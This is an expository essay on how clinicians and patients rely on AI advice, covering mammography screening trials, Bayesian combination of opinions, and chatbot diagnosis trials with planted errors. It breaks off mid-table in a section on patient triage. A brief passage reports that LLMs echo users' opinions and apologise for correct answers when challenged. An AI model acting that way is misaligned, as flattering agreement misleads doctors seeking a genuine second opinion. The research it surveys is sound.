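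In the MASAI trial, sensitivity was significantly higher with AI (80.5%) than without it (73.8%), and specificity was 98.5% in both groups. Sensitivity here is the share of cancers caught at screening, out of all those found either at screening or between screenings (interval cancers). A programme can raise it by finding cancers that would otherwise have become interval cancers, but also by finding cancers that would never have caused harm. Screening with AI found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, while interval cancers fell by only 0.2 per 1,000. A later screening would probably have found many of the extra cancers, and most were small invasive cancers that had not spread to the lymph nodes. But the trial didn't measure overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

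PRAIM was larger but not randomised. It covered 461,818 women at 12 German sites between July 2021 and February 2023. The 119 radiologists chose for each examination whether to use Vara's software. After statistical adjustment, radiologists detected 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.7 in the control group, an increase of 17.6% (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). Recall rates were similar, at 37.4 per 1,000 with AI and 38.3 without.

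The adjustment matters a lot in PRAIM. Radiologists could see the "normal" tag in their case list before they chose which software to use. Some read the tagged examinations with Vara's software and then switched to their usual program for the harder ones. This moved cancers into the control group, and without adjustment the two rates were 6.4 and 6.0. Eisemann and colleagues, who include staff from Vara, changed their planned analysis to correct for this and found similar results with several other methods. I find the correction fairly convincing, but MASAI is the stronger evidence because its radiologists had no such choice.

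The "normal" tag might also have encouraged omission errors. Radiologists spent a median of only 16 seconds on examinations that carried it. In the AI group, they found 20 cancers among 154,891 tagged examinations, or 1.3 per 10,000. In the control group, they found 25 cancers among the 107,164 examinations that the software would have tagged as normal, or 2.3 per 10,000. One would expect such a gap if the tag made radiologists less watchful, but the figures are unadjusted. Radiologists in the AI group also recalled slightly more of these women than those in the control group (1.2% compared with 1.1%), which doesn't suggest carelessness. Even if the tag caused the whole gap, radiologists would have missed about one additional cancer per 10,000 tagged women, while the AI group as a whole had about ten more cancers detected per 10,000 women.

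### Why the laboratory and the clinic differ

The laboratory experiments and the screening programmes measure different things, so choosing between them would be a mistake. Dratsch and colleagues measured what happens when the advice is wrong, while MASAI measured what happens on average across all women, most of whom get correct advice.

A rough calculation shows that a serious bias and a net benefit can exist together. In the example of 1,000 women, the aid misses 0.6 cancers. If radiologists with AI become 32 percentage points worse at finding those, as the readers with Lunit's system did, they miss about 0.2 more cancers per 1,000 women. They can make up for this by catching only about 4% more of the 5.4 cancers that the aid flags. The aided students in Skitka's experiment did better overall for the same reason. The 32-point figure comes from a set of mammograms with unusually many AI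 errors, so the calculation shows only that the results are compatible.

Workflow also affects how far radiologists can rely on AI. In PRAIM, radiologists committed themselves to a judgment before they saw an alert, so the alert could correct an omission but could not stop them from looking for themselves. The "normal" tag had no such safeguard. If either of the two readers found something suspicious, a conference of radiologists discussed the case before anyone recalled the woman. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* (2026) explains that radiologists in the Swedish study ScreenTrustCAD did not see the AI's results when they read the images. They therefore could not rely on those results in their reading, though the AI could send a case to the conference on its own.

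None of the large studies shows how much individual radiologists relied on the AI. MASAI compared two ways of organising the work, and it could have succeeded even if radiologists often relied too much on the AI in particular cases.

### Combining two opinions

A radiologist who sees an AI score has to combine it with their own reading. Bayes' rule gives the right answer:

final odds = initial odds × reader's likelihood ratio × AI's likelihood ratio

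A likelihood ratio measures how many times as often a finding occurs in people with the disease as in people without it. Suppose one patient in ten has the disease, so the initial odds are 1 to 9. The radiologist sees a shadow that is four times as common in people with the disease. The AI gives a high score, which is six times as common in people with the disease. The final odds are 1/9 × 4 × 6, or 24 to 9, which is a probability of 73%.

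This works only if the two findings are independent among people with the disease, and also among people without it. Otherwise, the AI's ratio has to be the one that applies given what the radiologist saw. Both read the same image, so if the AI's score was high mainly because of a shadow the radiologist had already noticed, it adds little. If it multiplies the odds of disease by 2 instead of 6, the final odds are 8 to 9, a probability of 47%. Using 6 would count the shadow twice and make disease look probable when it is slightly less likely than not.

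Even a calibrated AI probability is easy to misread. If one patient in ten has the disease and the AI gives a probability of 40%, its evidence has raised the odds of disease from 1:9 to 2:3, a likelihood ratio of 6. A radiologist might take 40% as a sign that the patient is probably fine and lower their own estimate, when they should usually raise it.

Earlier research on trust in automation had less need to consider whether two sources would make the same mistakes. Nothing in Skitka's engine-fire questionnaire suggested that the computer and the gauges would. A person and an AI reading the same X-ray are likely to share some mistakes, and nobody tells the person how many to expect.

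### How radiologists combine opinions

Economists have tested how far radiologists depart from Bayes' rule. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, recruited 227 radiologists to read chest X-rays from 324 past patients at Stanford. They first released the paper in July 2023, and the AI they used, CheXpert, dates from 2019. It was trained on 224,316 chest X-rays and gave the probability of each of several conditions.

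Every radiologist saw the X-ray, sometimes with the AI's probabilities, the patient's clinical history (such as the doctor's notes and laboratory results), or both. They moved a slider to show how likely they thought each condition was, and said whether the patient needed treatment or follow-up. Some radiologists read the same patients with and without AI, at least two weeks apart, so the researchers could see how the AI changed a radiologist's opinion of the same case.

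The researchers had no simple way to determine which readings were correct. An enlarged heart, for example, can be confirmed only by imaging, surgery or autopsy. So they used the average opinion of five experienced chest radiologists as their ground truth. They call it a diagnostic standard to make clear that it rests on agreement between experts. Under this standard, a radiologist who correctly disagreed with the panel would be marked as making an error.

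Judged this way, the AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, but giving them its probabilities did not improve their average performance, even though they moved their own estimates towards the AI's. The probabilities improved their answers when the AI was very confident and made them worse when it was uncertain. They also helped radiologists who were unsure and harmed the performance of those who were confident. Giving radiologists the clinical history did improve performance, but some of the improvement may come from having the same information as the five experts who set the standard.

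To explain the pattern, Agarwal and colleagues fitted this model:

log(final odds) = b × log(AI's likelihood ratio) + d × log(odds after own reading)

Someone who follows Bayes' rule has b and d both equal to 1 and uses the AI's likelihood ratio given what they have already seen. The radiologists instead gave the AI's evidence less weight than their own (b was smaller than d), which the economists call automation neglect, and treated the two as independent. The economists use "automation bias" for a b larger than d, a narrower meaning than the one in aviation research.

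The example with the shadow shows how the two mistakes interact. The radiologist's own reading gives a probability of 31%, and the AI should raise it to 47%. For underweighting, take b as 0.5, a value chosen only for illustration:

| What the radiologist does with the AI's evidence | Final probability |
|---|---|
| Ignores it | 31% |
| Uses it correctly | 47% |
| Underweights it | 39% |
| Treats it as independent | 73% |
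| Underweights it and treats it as independent | 52% |

Underweighting the AI's score can't do harm by itself, because the radiologist still moves part of the way towards the right answer. Treating the evidence as independent can do harm, although the two mistakes nearly cancel out in this example. If the AI's score had reflected only the shadow, the right answer would have stayed at 31%, but a radiologist who made both mistakes would still have moved to 52%. A person can therefore use an AI too little in general and still be misled by it in particular cases.

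This helps reconcile the experiment with the one by Dratsch and colleagues, whose radiologists followed wrong advice and rejected correct advice. It also fits the difference between trust and reliance. The radiologists who used CheXpert had seen evidence that it performed as well as specialists, along with 50 examples of its output. Afterwards, only 16% thought it was inaccurate. They said they trusted it but gave it too little weight.

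### Does it help to state how certain the aid is?

After the mammography experiment, Dratsch suggested showing radiologists the AI's confidence in each answer, according to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023). The chest X-ray experiment casts doubt on this suggestion, since CheXpert gave probabilities. But the idea is hard to test in radiology, because the ground truth is disputed and the AI and the radiologist work from the same image.

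Bartlett and McCarley (2017), in *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, removed both problems. Their volunteers judged whether blue or orange dots were more common in a series of patterns. In each pattern, every dot had a 52% chance of being one colour and a 48% chance of being the other. Before they answered, a simulated aid, not an AI model, displayed its answer with a number for the strength of its evidence, such as "Orange 2.14". The aid had a d′ of 3 and was right 93% of the time. Its errors were unrelated to the volunteers' errors, so it was correct to treat its evidence as independent. The volunteers also learned after every pattern whether they had been right.

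Working alone, they identified 82% of the orange patterns and wrongly called 14% of the blue ones orange, a d′ of about 2. The best possible combination of two independent judges has this sensitivity:

combined d′ = √(d′ of person² + d′ of aid²)

For values of 2 and 3, the result is 3.6, which means being right about 96% of the time. With the aid, the volunteers got about 90% right, which was better than they had done alone but worse than the aid would have done by itself. Bartlett and McCarley compared the volunteers' performance with seven models of how two judges might combine their views, and it came closest to the two least efficient models. In one, a person who disagrees with the aid flips a coin. In the other, the person defers to the aid at random, at a rate equal to its average accuracy.

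A second group of volunteers got the aid's answer without the number and did just as well, so the number made no measurable difference. Yet it was very informative. If the colours are equally common, "Orange 2.14" means a 99.8% chance that the pattern is orange, while "Orange 0.30" means only about 71%. People learned from the instructions that a higher number meant the aid was more likely to be right, but not how much more likely. The number wasn't a probability, so the experiment doesn't show whether a calibrated probability would have worked better.

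Later studies give limited reason to expect that people will use automated aids well. *No Effect of Cue Format on Automation Dependence* (2019) found that changing how an aid displayed its output did not help people use it better. In *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection* (2021), people used an aid almost perfectly when it was barely better than chance, but much less efficiently as it improved. *Benchmarking automation-aided performance in a forensic face matching task* (2024) found the same inefficiency when people judged whether two photographs showed the same face. Qualitative recommendations don't seem to solve the problem either, since *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) found that people also gave too little weight to AI recommendations in that form.

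Stated confidence does seem to help when people can check an answer easily. *Investigating the Effects of Classification Model Error Type on Trust-relevant Criteria* (Harris, Capiola and colleagues, 2025) describes earlier experiments in which people sorted images with the help of an AI model. They worked faster and more accurately with a model whose confidence matched its accuracy than with one that was confident about everything. Ordinary models are often overconfident, since they may give a confident answer about an image unlike any in their training data. In tasks like these, people can look at the image themselves when the model's confidence is low and see the right answer, so they don't need to combine two uncertain opinions.

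People can feel that they understand a model better without using it better. Harris and colleagues asked 130 people to correct a model that labelled pictures of cats and dogs. A yellow border marked every low-confidence answer, including all of the model's mistakes. For half the participants, the mistakes were mislabelled cats and dogs, and for the other half they were squirrels and other animals that the model had never learned to recognise. The second group responded faster and said they understood the model better, but they corrected fewer of its mistakes.

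### Dividing the cases instead

If people are bad at combining their judgments with an AI's, it may be better not to ask them to. Agarwal and colleagues calculated who should diagnose each patient, weighing the harm from mistakes against the cost of a radiologist's time. For most patients, the best choice was either the AI alone or a radiologist alone. Only a few should have gone to a radiologist who could see the AI's answer. If radiologists had combined the evidence correctly, showing them the AI's answer would have been best for many more patients. *OmniMechanism Design for Human-AI Collaboration with Impressionable Minds* (2026) later examined the same three options, using 4,770 readings from the experiment.

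In the PRAIM study of breast screening, radiologists in the AI group recalled 1,905 women whose examinations the software had tagged as normal, and found 20 cancers among them. Eisemann and colleagues estimated that if nobody had read any of the examinations tagged as normal, the cancer detection rate would still have been about 17% higher than in the control group, the recall rate would have been 15% lower, and radiologists would have had 57% fewer examinations to read.

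However, the 20 cancers would have gone undetected at that screening, and the calculation assumes that the threshold remains suitable. The NHS sites had to reset their thresholds when the images changed. A screening programme that stopped having radiologists read the "normal" examinations would learn of the software's mistakes only when the women were later diagnosed with cancer, unless radiologists still read a sample.

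## Doctors using a chatbot's diagnosis

Mammography software gives each examination one score, so researchers can set a threshold and count how often it leads to the right decision. A doctor who describes a patient to ChatGPT gets several paragraphs, which may name three possible diseases, list the findings for and against each, and recommend tests. This is generative output, meaning text that a model composes for each request rather than choosing from a fixed set of messages.

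*Appropriate reliance on GenAI*, a Microsoft review of about 50 papers by Passi, Dhanorkar and Vorvoreanu, points out that most studies of reliance assume that somebody knows the correct answer and that advice is either wholly right or wholly wrong. Generated text often breaks both assumptions. A reply can name the right disease and recommend the wrong test. Asking the same question again can produce a different reply, so a colleague who repeats it may not be checking the same advice. LLMs also tend to echo their users' opinions, unlike the gauges in Skitka's simulator, which read the same whatever the student believed. When asked whether they are sure, LLMs often apologise and drop a correct answer. A doctor who mentions a suspected diagnosis may therefore get agreement that is of little use as a second opinion.

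Suppose a chatbot's reply makes 20 claims, each with a 95% chance of being correct. If the errors are independent, the chance that the whole reply is correct is about 36% (0.95^20). If every error comes from a single misreading of the case, so that the claims are either all right or all wrong, 95% of replies are entirely correct. If every reply contains exactly one error, no reply is entirely correct. Each claim is 95% reliable in all three scenarios, so that figure alone doesn't show how often a whole reply is correct. It also gives a wrong dose the same weight as a wrong remark about how common a disease is. Before anyone can apply something like the 70% rule of thumb to a chatbot, they have to decide what counts as one piece of advice and how much of it has to be right.

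### When checking is worth the effort

Verification cost is the time and effort of checking a piece of advice, which in Skitka's simulator meant a glance. A doctor who doubts a chatbot's diagnosis may have to reread the notes, look up a guideline or order a test. A simple rule is to check when:

chance of error × loss from acting on the error > verification cost

Suppose checking a diagnosis takes 5 minutes and acting on a wrong one wastes an hour on repeat appointments and tests. Checking then saves time on average if the chance of error is above 5/60, or about 8%. If 10% of the chatbot's diagnoses are wrong, skipping the check loses an average of 6 minutes per patient, so the doctor should check. But if the reply is so well written that the doctor puts the chance of error at 5%, the expected loss seems to be only 3 minutes, and the doctor skips the check. Because the true risk is still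 10%, this wastes an average of a minute per patient compared with checking.

The loss is often far larger than an hour. If a missed diagnosis does harm worth 100 hours, the tipping point falls to about 0.08%, and a doctor who underestimates the risk by half will still check. The rule also assumes that a check always reveals the error. If a quick look at a guideline catches only half of the wrong diagnoses, the check in the first example saves 3 minutes on average but takes 5, so even a doctor who knows the true risk would be right to skip it.

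Passi and colleagues report that people often treat fluency, length and speed as signs of accuracy. But text can also make an answer easier to check. In their example, a user who is told only that a maze has a way through must solve it to check, but can follow a drawn path in seconds. A chatbot's reasons may make its answer easier to check in the same way, or they may only make it more convincing. Sánchez considers it plausible that fluent text makes automation bias more likely, but none of the studies in that review tested this directly.

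### What access to a chatbot adds

*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a chatbot improves doctors' diagnoses. In November and December 2023, 50 US physicians had an hour to work through up to six written cases based on real patients. All of them could use their usual reference sources, and half could also use GPT-4. The cases had never been public, so they could not have been in GPT-4's training data.

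For each case, the physicians wrote three possible diagnoses, the findings for and against each, a final diagnosis and up to three next steps. Graders who didn't know which group a physician belonged to scored each part. This is a sensible way to mark answers that can be partly right, but it means that a score of 76% doesn't show that 76% of the diagnoses were correct.

The physicians' median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. After adjustment, the difference was 2 percentage points (95% confidence interval −4 to 8). GPT-4 alone had a median of 92%. Some of the gap between GPT-4 alone and the physicians who used it may be due to disuse, as with the radiologists who gave CheXpert's probabilities too little weight. But the physicians may also have received worse advice, because they wrote their own prompts, while the researchers had refined the prompt they used for GPT-4 alone. GPT-4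 alone also answered each of the six cases only three times, and its lead over the physicians without it could be anywhere from 2 to 30 points.

A later trial in Pakistan found a much larger benefit. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* reports that 58 physicians completed the trial between December 2024 and May 2025. Those with an LLM scored 71.4%, compared with 42.6% for those with conventional resources. The abstract concludes that education in using LLMs is critical, but both groups had taken a course on it, so the trial can't show what the course contributed. The group without an LLM also scored much lower than its counterpart in the American trial, which left more room to improve.

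The LLM alone still outperformed the physicians who used it by 11.5 points. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes two further trials with a similar pattern. In one by Goh and colleagues, physicians with GPT-4 made better decisions about patients' care but took longer, and they didn't clearly outperform GPT-4 alone. In a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, AI improved physicians' diagnoses whether it gave the first opinion or the second, but physicians with AI were again not clearly better than the AI alone.

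These results make it harder to say what appropriate reliance is. Passi and colleagues describe a proposal by Fok and Weld to judge reliance by what a person could reasonably expect. By that standard, if the AI is usually better than the doctor at a task, following it is appropriate even when it turns out to be wrong, whereas the usual definition would call this over-reliance. The two standards hardly differed in Skitka's simulator, because the gauges exposed every wrong instruction, but a doctor with a vignette and a chatbot often has no such check.

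### Errors that researchers inserted

Researchers can measure over-reliance directly by planting errors in a chatbot's recommendations. *Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) is the protocol for a second trial in Pakistan, which used this method with ChatGPT-4o. The trial ran from June to August 2025 with 44 physicians, who had all completed 20 hours of training that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes for six vignettes and could choose whether to open ChatGPT's recommendation. One group got the recommendations unaltered, and the other got them with errors planted in three of the six. The trial's registration, Lahore University of Management Sciences' *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, describes these errors as subtle but clinically significant, and as ones that a trained doctor should be able to identify.

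*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that physicians with unaltered advice scored 84.9% on average, and those with the altered advice scored 73.3%. After adjustment, the difference was 14 points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). For the single most likely diagnosis, the adjusted difference was 18.3 points.

These averages cover all six cases, although only three contained planted errors. If the two groups did equally well on the other three, the errors lowered scores by about 28 points on each case that contained one. NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT. If the errors did not affect the rest, they lowered scores on those cases by around 40 points among the participants who consulted it. That is a large effect for optional advice, but the scoring amplifies it. Naming the most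 accurate diagnosis earned 18 points, while each supporting finding earned one, so a physician who reasoned well about the evidence and then chose the planted diagnosis lost most of the marks.

Because the comparison group had good advice, the trial shows that bad advice was worse than good advice, but not whether it was worse than no advice. In the earlier Pakistani trial, physicians without an LLM scored only 42.6%, which hints that even advice with errors in half the cases might be better than none, but the trials' cases may have differed in difficulty. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated study of 223 healthcare professionals that included an unaided baseline, and incorrect AI advice reduced accuracy significantly below that baseline.

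### A traffic light from other models

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) then tested a remedy. The researchers gave 72 AI-trained physicians six vignettes with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, and again planted errors in three. Half also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests, along with a numerical rating and a coloured light for each case. This half scored 7.6 points higher than those who saw only the recommendations (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

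Three LLMs supplied the ratings. Lahore University of Management Sciences' *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, the trial's registration, lists them as Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1, so one of the three was rating its own advice. The plan was to average their confidence in each recommendation. The light would be red if the average fell below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, green if it was 100%, and orange in between.

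In Skitka's second experiment, the word "Verify" beside every instruction had no effect. It appeared whether the instruction was right or wrong, so it didn't help students decide when to check. The traffic light changes from case to case, so a doctor with limited time can focus on the red ones. Under the checking rule, the light corrects the doctor's estimate of the chance of error. The trial can't separate the light's effect from that of the general accuracy figure, though, because the same physicians saw both.

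The benefit would probably be smaller in practice, since errors affected half of the study's cases. If warnings caused the entire gain on the flawed cases, they added about 15 points there. With errors in one case in ten, the average gain would be about 1.5 points. If the warnings also made physicians reject some good advice, a loss of 2 points on the sound cases would cancel that gain.

Planted errors also make the raters' job easier. When a researcher replaces a good diagnosis with a bad one, a capable LLM may well detect the error because it would have given the good one. But if ChatGPT gets a difficult case wrong, models trained on similar medical literature may make the same mistake and turn the light green. A radiologist and an AI model reading the same X-ray can also make the same mistake, and here two or three of the opinions come from machines.

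### Errors that models made themselves

A model's own errors, unlike planted ones, tend to occur on cases that are also hard for doctors. This makes them difficult to study, because if a doctor and a chatbot give the same wrong diagnosis, the doctor may have followed the chatbot or made the mistake independently.

*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) provides a way to tell how often the second explanation applies. In April and May 2025, 13 Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients that ran on GPT-4o. An assistant built on GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini listened to each conversation and suggested diagnoses and further questions. The researchers randomly chose whether the doctor could see the suggestions, but recorded the suggestions either way. The table, calculated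 from their counts, gives the share of consultations in which the doctor's first diagnosis matched the assistant's.

| | Suggestions visible | Suggestions hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant right | 82% (73 of 89) | 64% (47 of 73) |
| Assistant wrong | 57% (29 of 51) | 40% (19 of 47) |

Doctors made the same mistakes as the assistant 57% of the time when they saw its wrong suggestions and 40% of the time when the suggestions were hidden. Without that comparison, the 57% could be mistaken for the rate at which doctors followed bad advice. The difference is about 17 points, but its adjusted confidence interval runs from −2.7 to 36.8, so it could be zero. One reason doctors who saw no advice made the same mistakes is that the assistant had only the patient's answers to the doctor's questions. If the doctor forgot to ask about a symptom, neither had that information.

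Visible suggestions raised doctors' agreement with the assistant by a similar amount whether the suggestions were right or wrong, so the doctors seem not to have been very good at telling when to follow them. They still benefited, because the assistant was right more often than it was wrong. Doctors listed up to three diagnoses, and the correct one was among them in 74.6% of consultations with visible suggestions and 62.3% without, after adjustment. Consultations took about 11% longer with the suggestions. In the easiest quarter of cases, doctors did 7.7 points worse with the assistant, although that analysis was exploratory. The study deliberately used difficult cases, and its listed affiliations include Medsys AI, which made the assistant.

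In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) separated the two explanations by having physicians answer first. Their 46 dermatology physicians each answered 16 multiple-choice questions, then saw an answer from CORA and could change their own. CORA is a system built on Llama-4 Scout that searches medical texts and cites passages from them. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

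Their counts also show how far the errors overlapped:

| Physician's first answer | CORA right | CORA wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 473 | 48 |
| Wrong | 171 | 44 |

The physicians' initial answers were wrong in 27% of the decisions where CORA was right, and in 48% of those where it was wrong. In the other 48 decisions where CORA was wrong, the physicians started with a correct answer and gave it up 17 times, or about 35%.

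A randomised experiment with planted errors answers a narrower question. It shows that wrong advice can lead physicians away from answers they would otherwise have got right. It probably overstates the average harm of a model's mistakes, because the errors are planted in cases that the physicians could handle. But it may understate how hard a model's mistakes are to notice, since the Pakistani researchers chose errors that trained doctors should be able to spot.

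In *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026), five junior specialists diagnosed patients alone and then saw an AI agent's suggestions. They corrected between 35% and 47% of their initial mistakes, but sometimes replaced a correct diagnosis with a wrong one. On the rarest diseases, their accuracy varied widely when they worked alone, but was between 47% and 50% for all five with the agent. A doctor who knows little about a disease has little basis for judging the advice, so the accuracy of the diagnosis depends mostly on the agent.

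The newest model that gave advice in these vignette trials was GPT-5.1, and several trials used GPT-4 or GPT-4o. When Chanda and colleagues ran CORA on recent case reports without physicians, it answered 62.2% correctly with Llama 4 and 80.5% with GPT-5. A better model leaves fewer errors to catch, but flight-simulator studies from the early 1990s suggest that people also catch a smaller share of errors when an aid rarely fails. It is not yet known whether this is true of doctors using the latest chatbots.

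### Reasons and citations

If a chatbot gives its reasons, a doctor might use them to find its mistakes. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) compared three ways of presenting GPT-4's advice. They gave 101 US radiologists 20 cases, each with a short description and a scan, and did not correct GPT-4's errors. One group got a diagnosis with little or no explanation, another got a list of five possible diagnoses with a brief justification for each, and a third got GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning. A control group worked without AI.

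| Format | GPT-4's own accuracy | Radiologists' gain over control | Agreement with GPT-4 when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis only | 75% | 5.0 points | 25% to 31% |
| List of five | 65% (first on the list) | 2.5 points | 63% to 80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 30% |

Only the gain from step-by-step reasoning was statistically significant. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists judge whether the advice was correct, but the evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence for the gain. Radiologists who saw the reasoning agreed with wrong diagnoses about as often as those who saw almost no explanation. When GPT-4's diagnosis was right, they accepted it 91% of the time if the reasoning was also right and 94% of the time if the reasoning was wrong. If they had been checking the steps, wrong reasoning would presumably have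 made them less likely to accept the diagnosis.

Part of the gain may have come from GPT-4 being more accurate when it reasoned step by step. The advantage remained after a statistical adjustment for this, but it was no longer significant when the researchers kept only the cases on which GPT-4 was equally right or wrong in all three formats. The figures for wrong advice are also based on few cases, since GPT-4 made four mistakes with step-by-step reasoning, five with the diagnosis alone and seven with the list.

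The result for the list is more surprising, because a list of alternatives seems likely to encourage doctors to reconsider. The first diagnosis was wrong in seven cases, and in three of those the right one was further down the list. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that five named options make a list feel complete, so doctors stop looking for others. This could explain the cases where the right diagnosis was missing, but not why radiologists stuck with the first one when the right one was also listed.

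Citations seem to offer a better check than reasons, since a doctor can read the source. Chanda and colleagues asked their physicians to judge whether each cited passage supported CORA's answer. When the physicians had been wrong and CORA was right, they used this evidence well, adopting its answer 77% of the time if they thought a citation supported it and 34% if they didn't. But when they had been right and CORA was wrong, they kept their own answer in 23 of 25 decisions where no citation seemed to support CORA, and in only 8 of 23 where one seemed to. A passage can concern the right disease or drug without establishing the answer, and the physicians didn't reliably notice the difference.

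These numbers are small, and the researchers didn't assign good and bad citations at random. The physicians also rated the passages after seeing CORA's answer. A physician who already found the answer persuasive may have rated its citation generously, so the change of mind may have caused the high rating rather than resulted from it.

Expertise seems to affect how people use such text. Xu, Duhaime and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, tested explanations of an AI model's skin diagnoses on 623 laypeople and 153 primary care physicians. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an account of the version published in Nature Medicine in August 2026, reports that LLM-written explanations raised laypeople's accuracy by about 13% when the AI was right and lowered it by about 21% when it was wrong. The physicians' accuracy held steady even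 when the AI was wrong, but they deferred to it more if they saw its answer before forming their own, especially when an LLM's explanation came with it. This is some evidence that doctors should commit to their own judgment before they read a chatbot's answer, as PRAIM's radiologists did before they saw an alert.

### How close this is to automation bias in the cockpit

The results of the Pakistani trial with planted errors fit automation bias as researchers first described it. Like Skitka's students, physicians made commission errors with the contradicting evidence in front of them. The trial measured their answers and not what they read, so it can't show whether they had looked at that evidence properly.

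Chanda and colleagues argue that their physicians deferred to the system selectively. A person who deferred indiscriminately would adopt nearly all of its correct answers and resist almost none of its wrong ones. These physicians adopted 64% of the correct answers that could have helped them and resisted 65% of the wrong ones that could have hurt them. They had also looked at the evidence, since they had to rate every citation before going on, but they failed to weigh it properly. This failure isn't entirely new, because some of Manzey's students opened every reading they needed and still misreported what the readings showed.

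The clearer difference from the older experiments is the source of the information used to check the advice. Skitka's gauges worked separately from the aid, so an error in the aid did not affect them. CORA, however, selected the passages that physicians used to judge its answers. A chatbot that misreads a case will also usually give reasons that fit the misreading. In Spitzer's experiment, whenever GPT-4 reasoned its way to a wrong diagnosis, the reasoning was wrong too. A doctor can check more thoroughly than Skitka's students did and still find nothing that contradicts the advice, unless they go back to the patient or to a source the chatbot didn't choose. That again increases the work of checking, which citations were supposed to reduce.

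### Chatbots and real patients

In all of these studies the patients were simulated or existed only on paper, and the researchers knew the correct answers. There is less evidence from clinics. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, published in January 2026, reports a randomised trial of a chatbot called PreA. To check whether physicians had copied PreA's assessments, the researchers tested whether a classifier could distinguish the notes of physicians who had its help from the notes of those who didn't. The classifier did little better than chance, which the researchers regard as compelling evidence against direct adoption. The result does count against wholesale copying, but the notes would look much the same if physicians had ignored PreA or had occasionally followed its wrong advice.

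Google tested its medical chatbot AMIE with patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. The patients described their symptoms to AMIE up to five days before an appointment. According to Digital Trends' *A clinical study with Google’s special chatbot shows a strong future*, AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included the eventual diagnosis in 90% of cases, and supervising physicians caught one fabricated statement. Doctors read AMIE's transcript before 44 of the 98 visits. They said reading it helped them prepare for 33 of those visits and could have changed their approach in 25.

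The doctors used AMIE's work in fewer than half of the visits, and when they did, it often had some influence. These results don't show how often that influence was for the better. The study, which The Lancet published on 8 October 2026, mainly tested safety and had no comparison group. Báo Mới's *Thử nghiệm chatbot AI hỗ trợ bác sĩ* reports that Google will next compare visits with and without the chatbot across the United States.

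## Patients asking a chatbot whether to seek care

The doctors in these trials had been trained to know which symptoms matter. Patients often don't know, and telephone advice lines have long had to allow for that. Their nurses typically follow a structured triage protocol, a script for deciding how soon a caller needs care. The nurse picks the script for the caller's main complaint and asks its questions in a fixed order, starting with those that would reveal immediate danger. For a headache, for example, the nurse asks early on whether the pain came on suddenly, because that can mean bleeding around the brain. Each answer leads to another question or to one of a few fixed levels of urgency, such as calling an ambulance, seeing a doctor today or staying at home.

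Callers can still describe their symptoms badly, and no instrument shows the correct level of urgency. But the protocol makes triage much more like a structured task, since its designers listed the questions and possible conclusions in advance. A caller doesn't need to know that sudden onset matters, because the nurse will ask about it.

In an open conversation with a chatbot, the user decides what to mention, whereas a hospital alert can take its data from the patient's record. The user also has to interpret the reply, because it may offer several possible causes and some conditional advice instead of a single recommendation. Many people now seek advice this way. *CARE-Bench* (2026) cites a 2026 poll by KFF, a US health policy organisation, in which 32% of US adults said they had used AI chatbots for health information in the past year. Of those, 41%, or about 13% of all US adults, said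 a major reason was to look something up before deciding whether to see a provider.

### Three steps to the right decision

A chatbot leads someone to the right level of care if the user supplies the key facts, the model gives good advice on those facts, and the user takes up the advice:

chance of success = chance of supplying the key facts × chance of good advice, given those facts × chance of taking up good advice

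Suppose the chances are 80%, 90% and 70%. The product is about 50%, even though each step usually goes well. A perfect model would raise it only to 56%, while a chatbot that always got the key facts by asking for them would raise it to 63%. The formula leaves out people who reach the right decision some other way, such as by ignoring bad advice, so the overall success rate will be higher. Judging whether the chatbot helped requires comparing that rate with the rate for people without it.

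Doctors get the key facts by taking a history. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) cites a 1975 study of 80 new outpatients in which the diagnosis doctors made from the referral letter and history matched the final diagnosis for 66 patients. A chatbot can't examine anyone, so it depends on the history even more than those doctors did.

### What happened when people used the models

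*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) compared models working alone with people using the same models. Between August and October 2024, 1,298 UK adults acted out one or two of ten medical scenarios. In one, a 20-year-old student suddenly develops a severe headache at the cinema. Participants chose a level of care on a five-point scale, from self-care to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions they had considered. Three doctors had agreed on the right level for each scenario, and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

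The researchers randomly assigned participants to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or a control group. The control group could use whatever they normally would at home, which was mostly a search engine or a trusted website such as the NHS's. The others could send their chatbot as many messages as they liked.

| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
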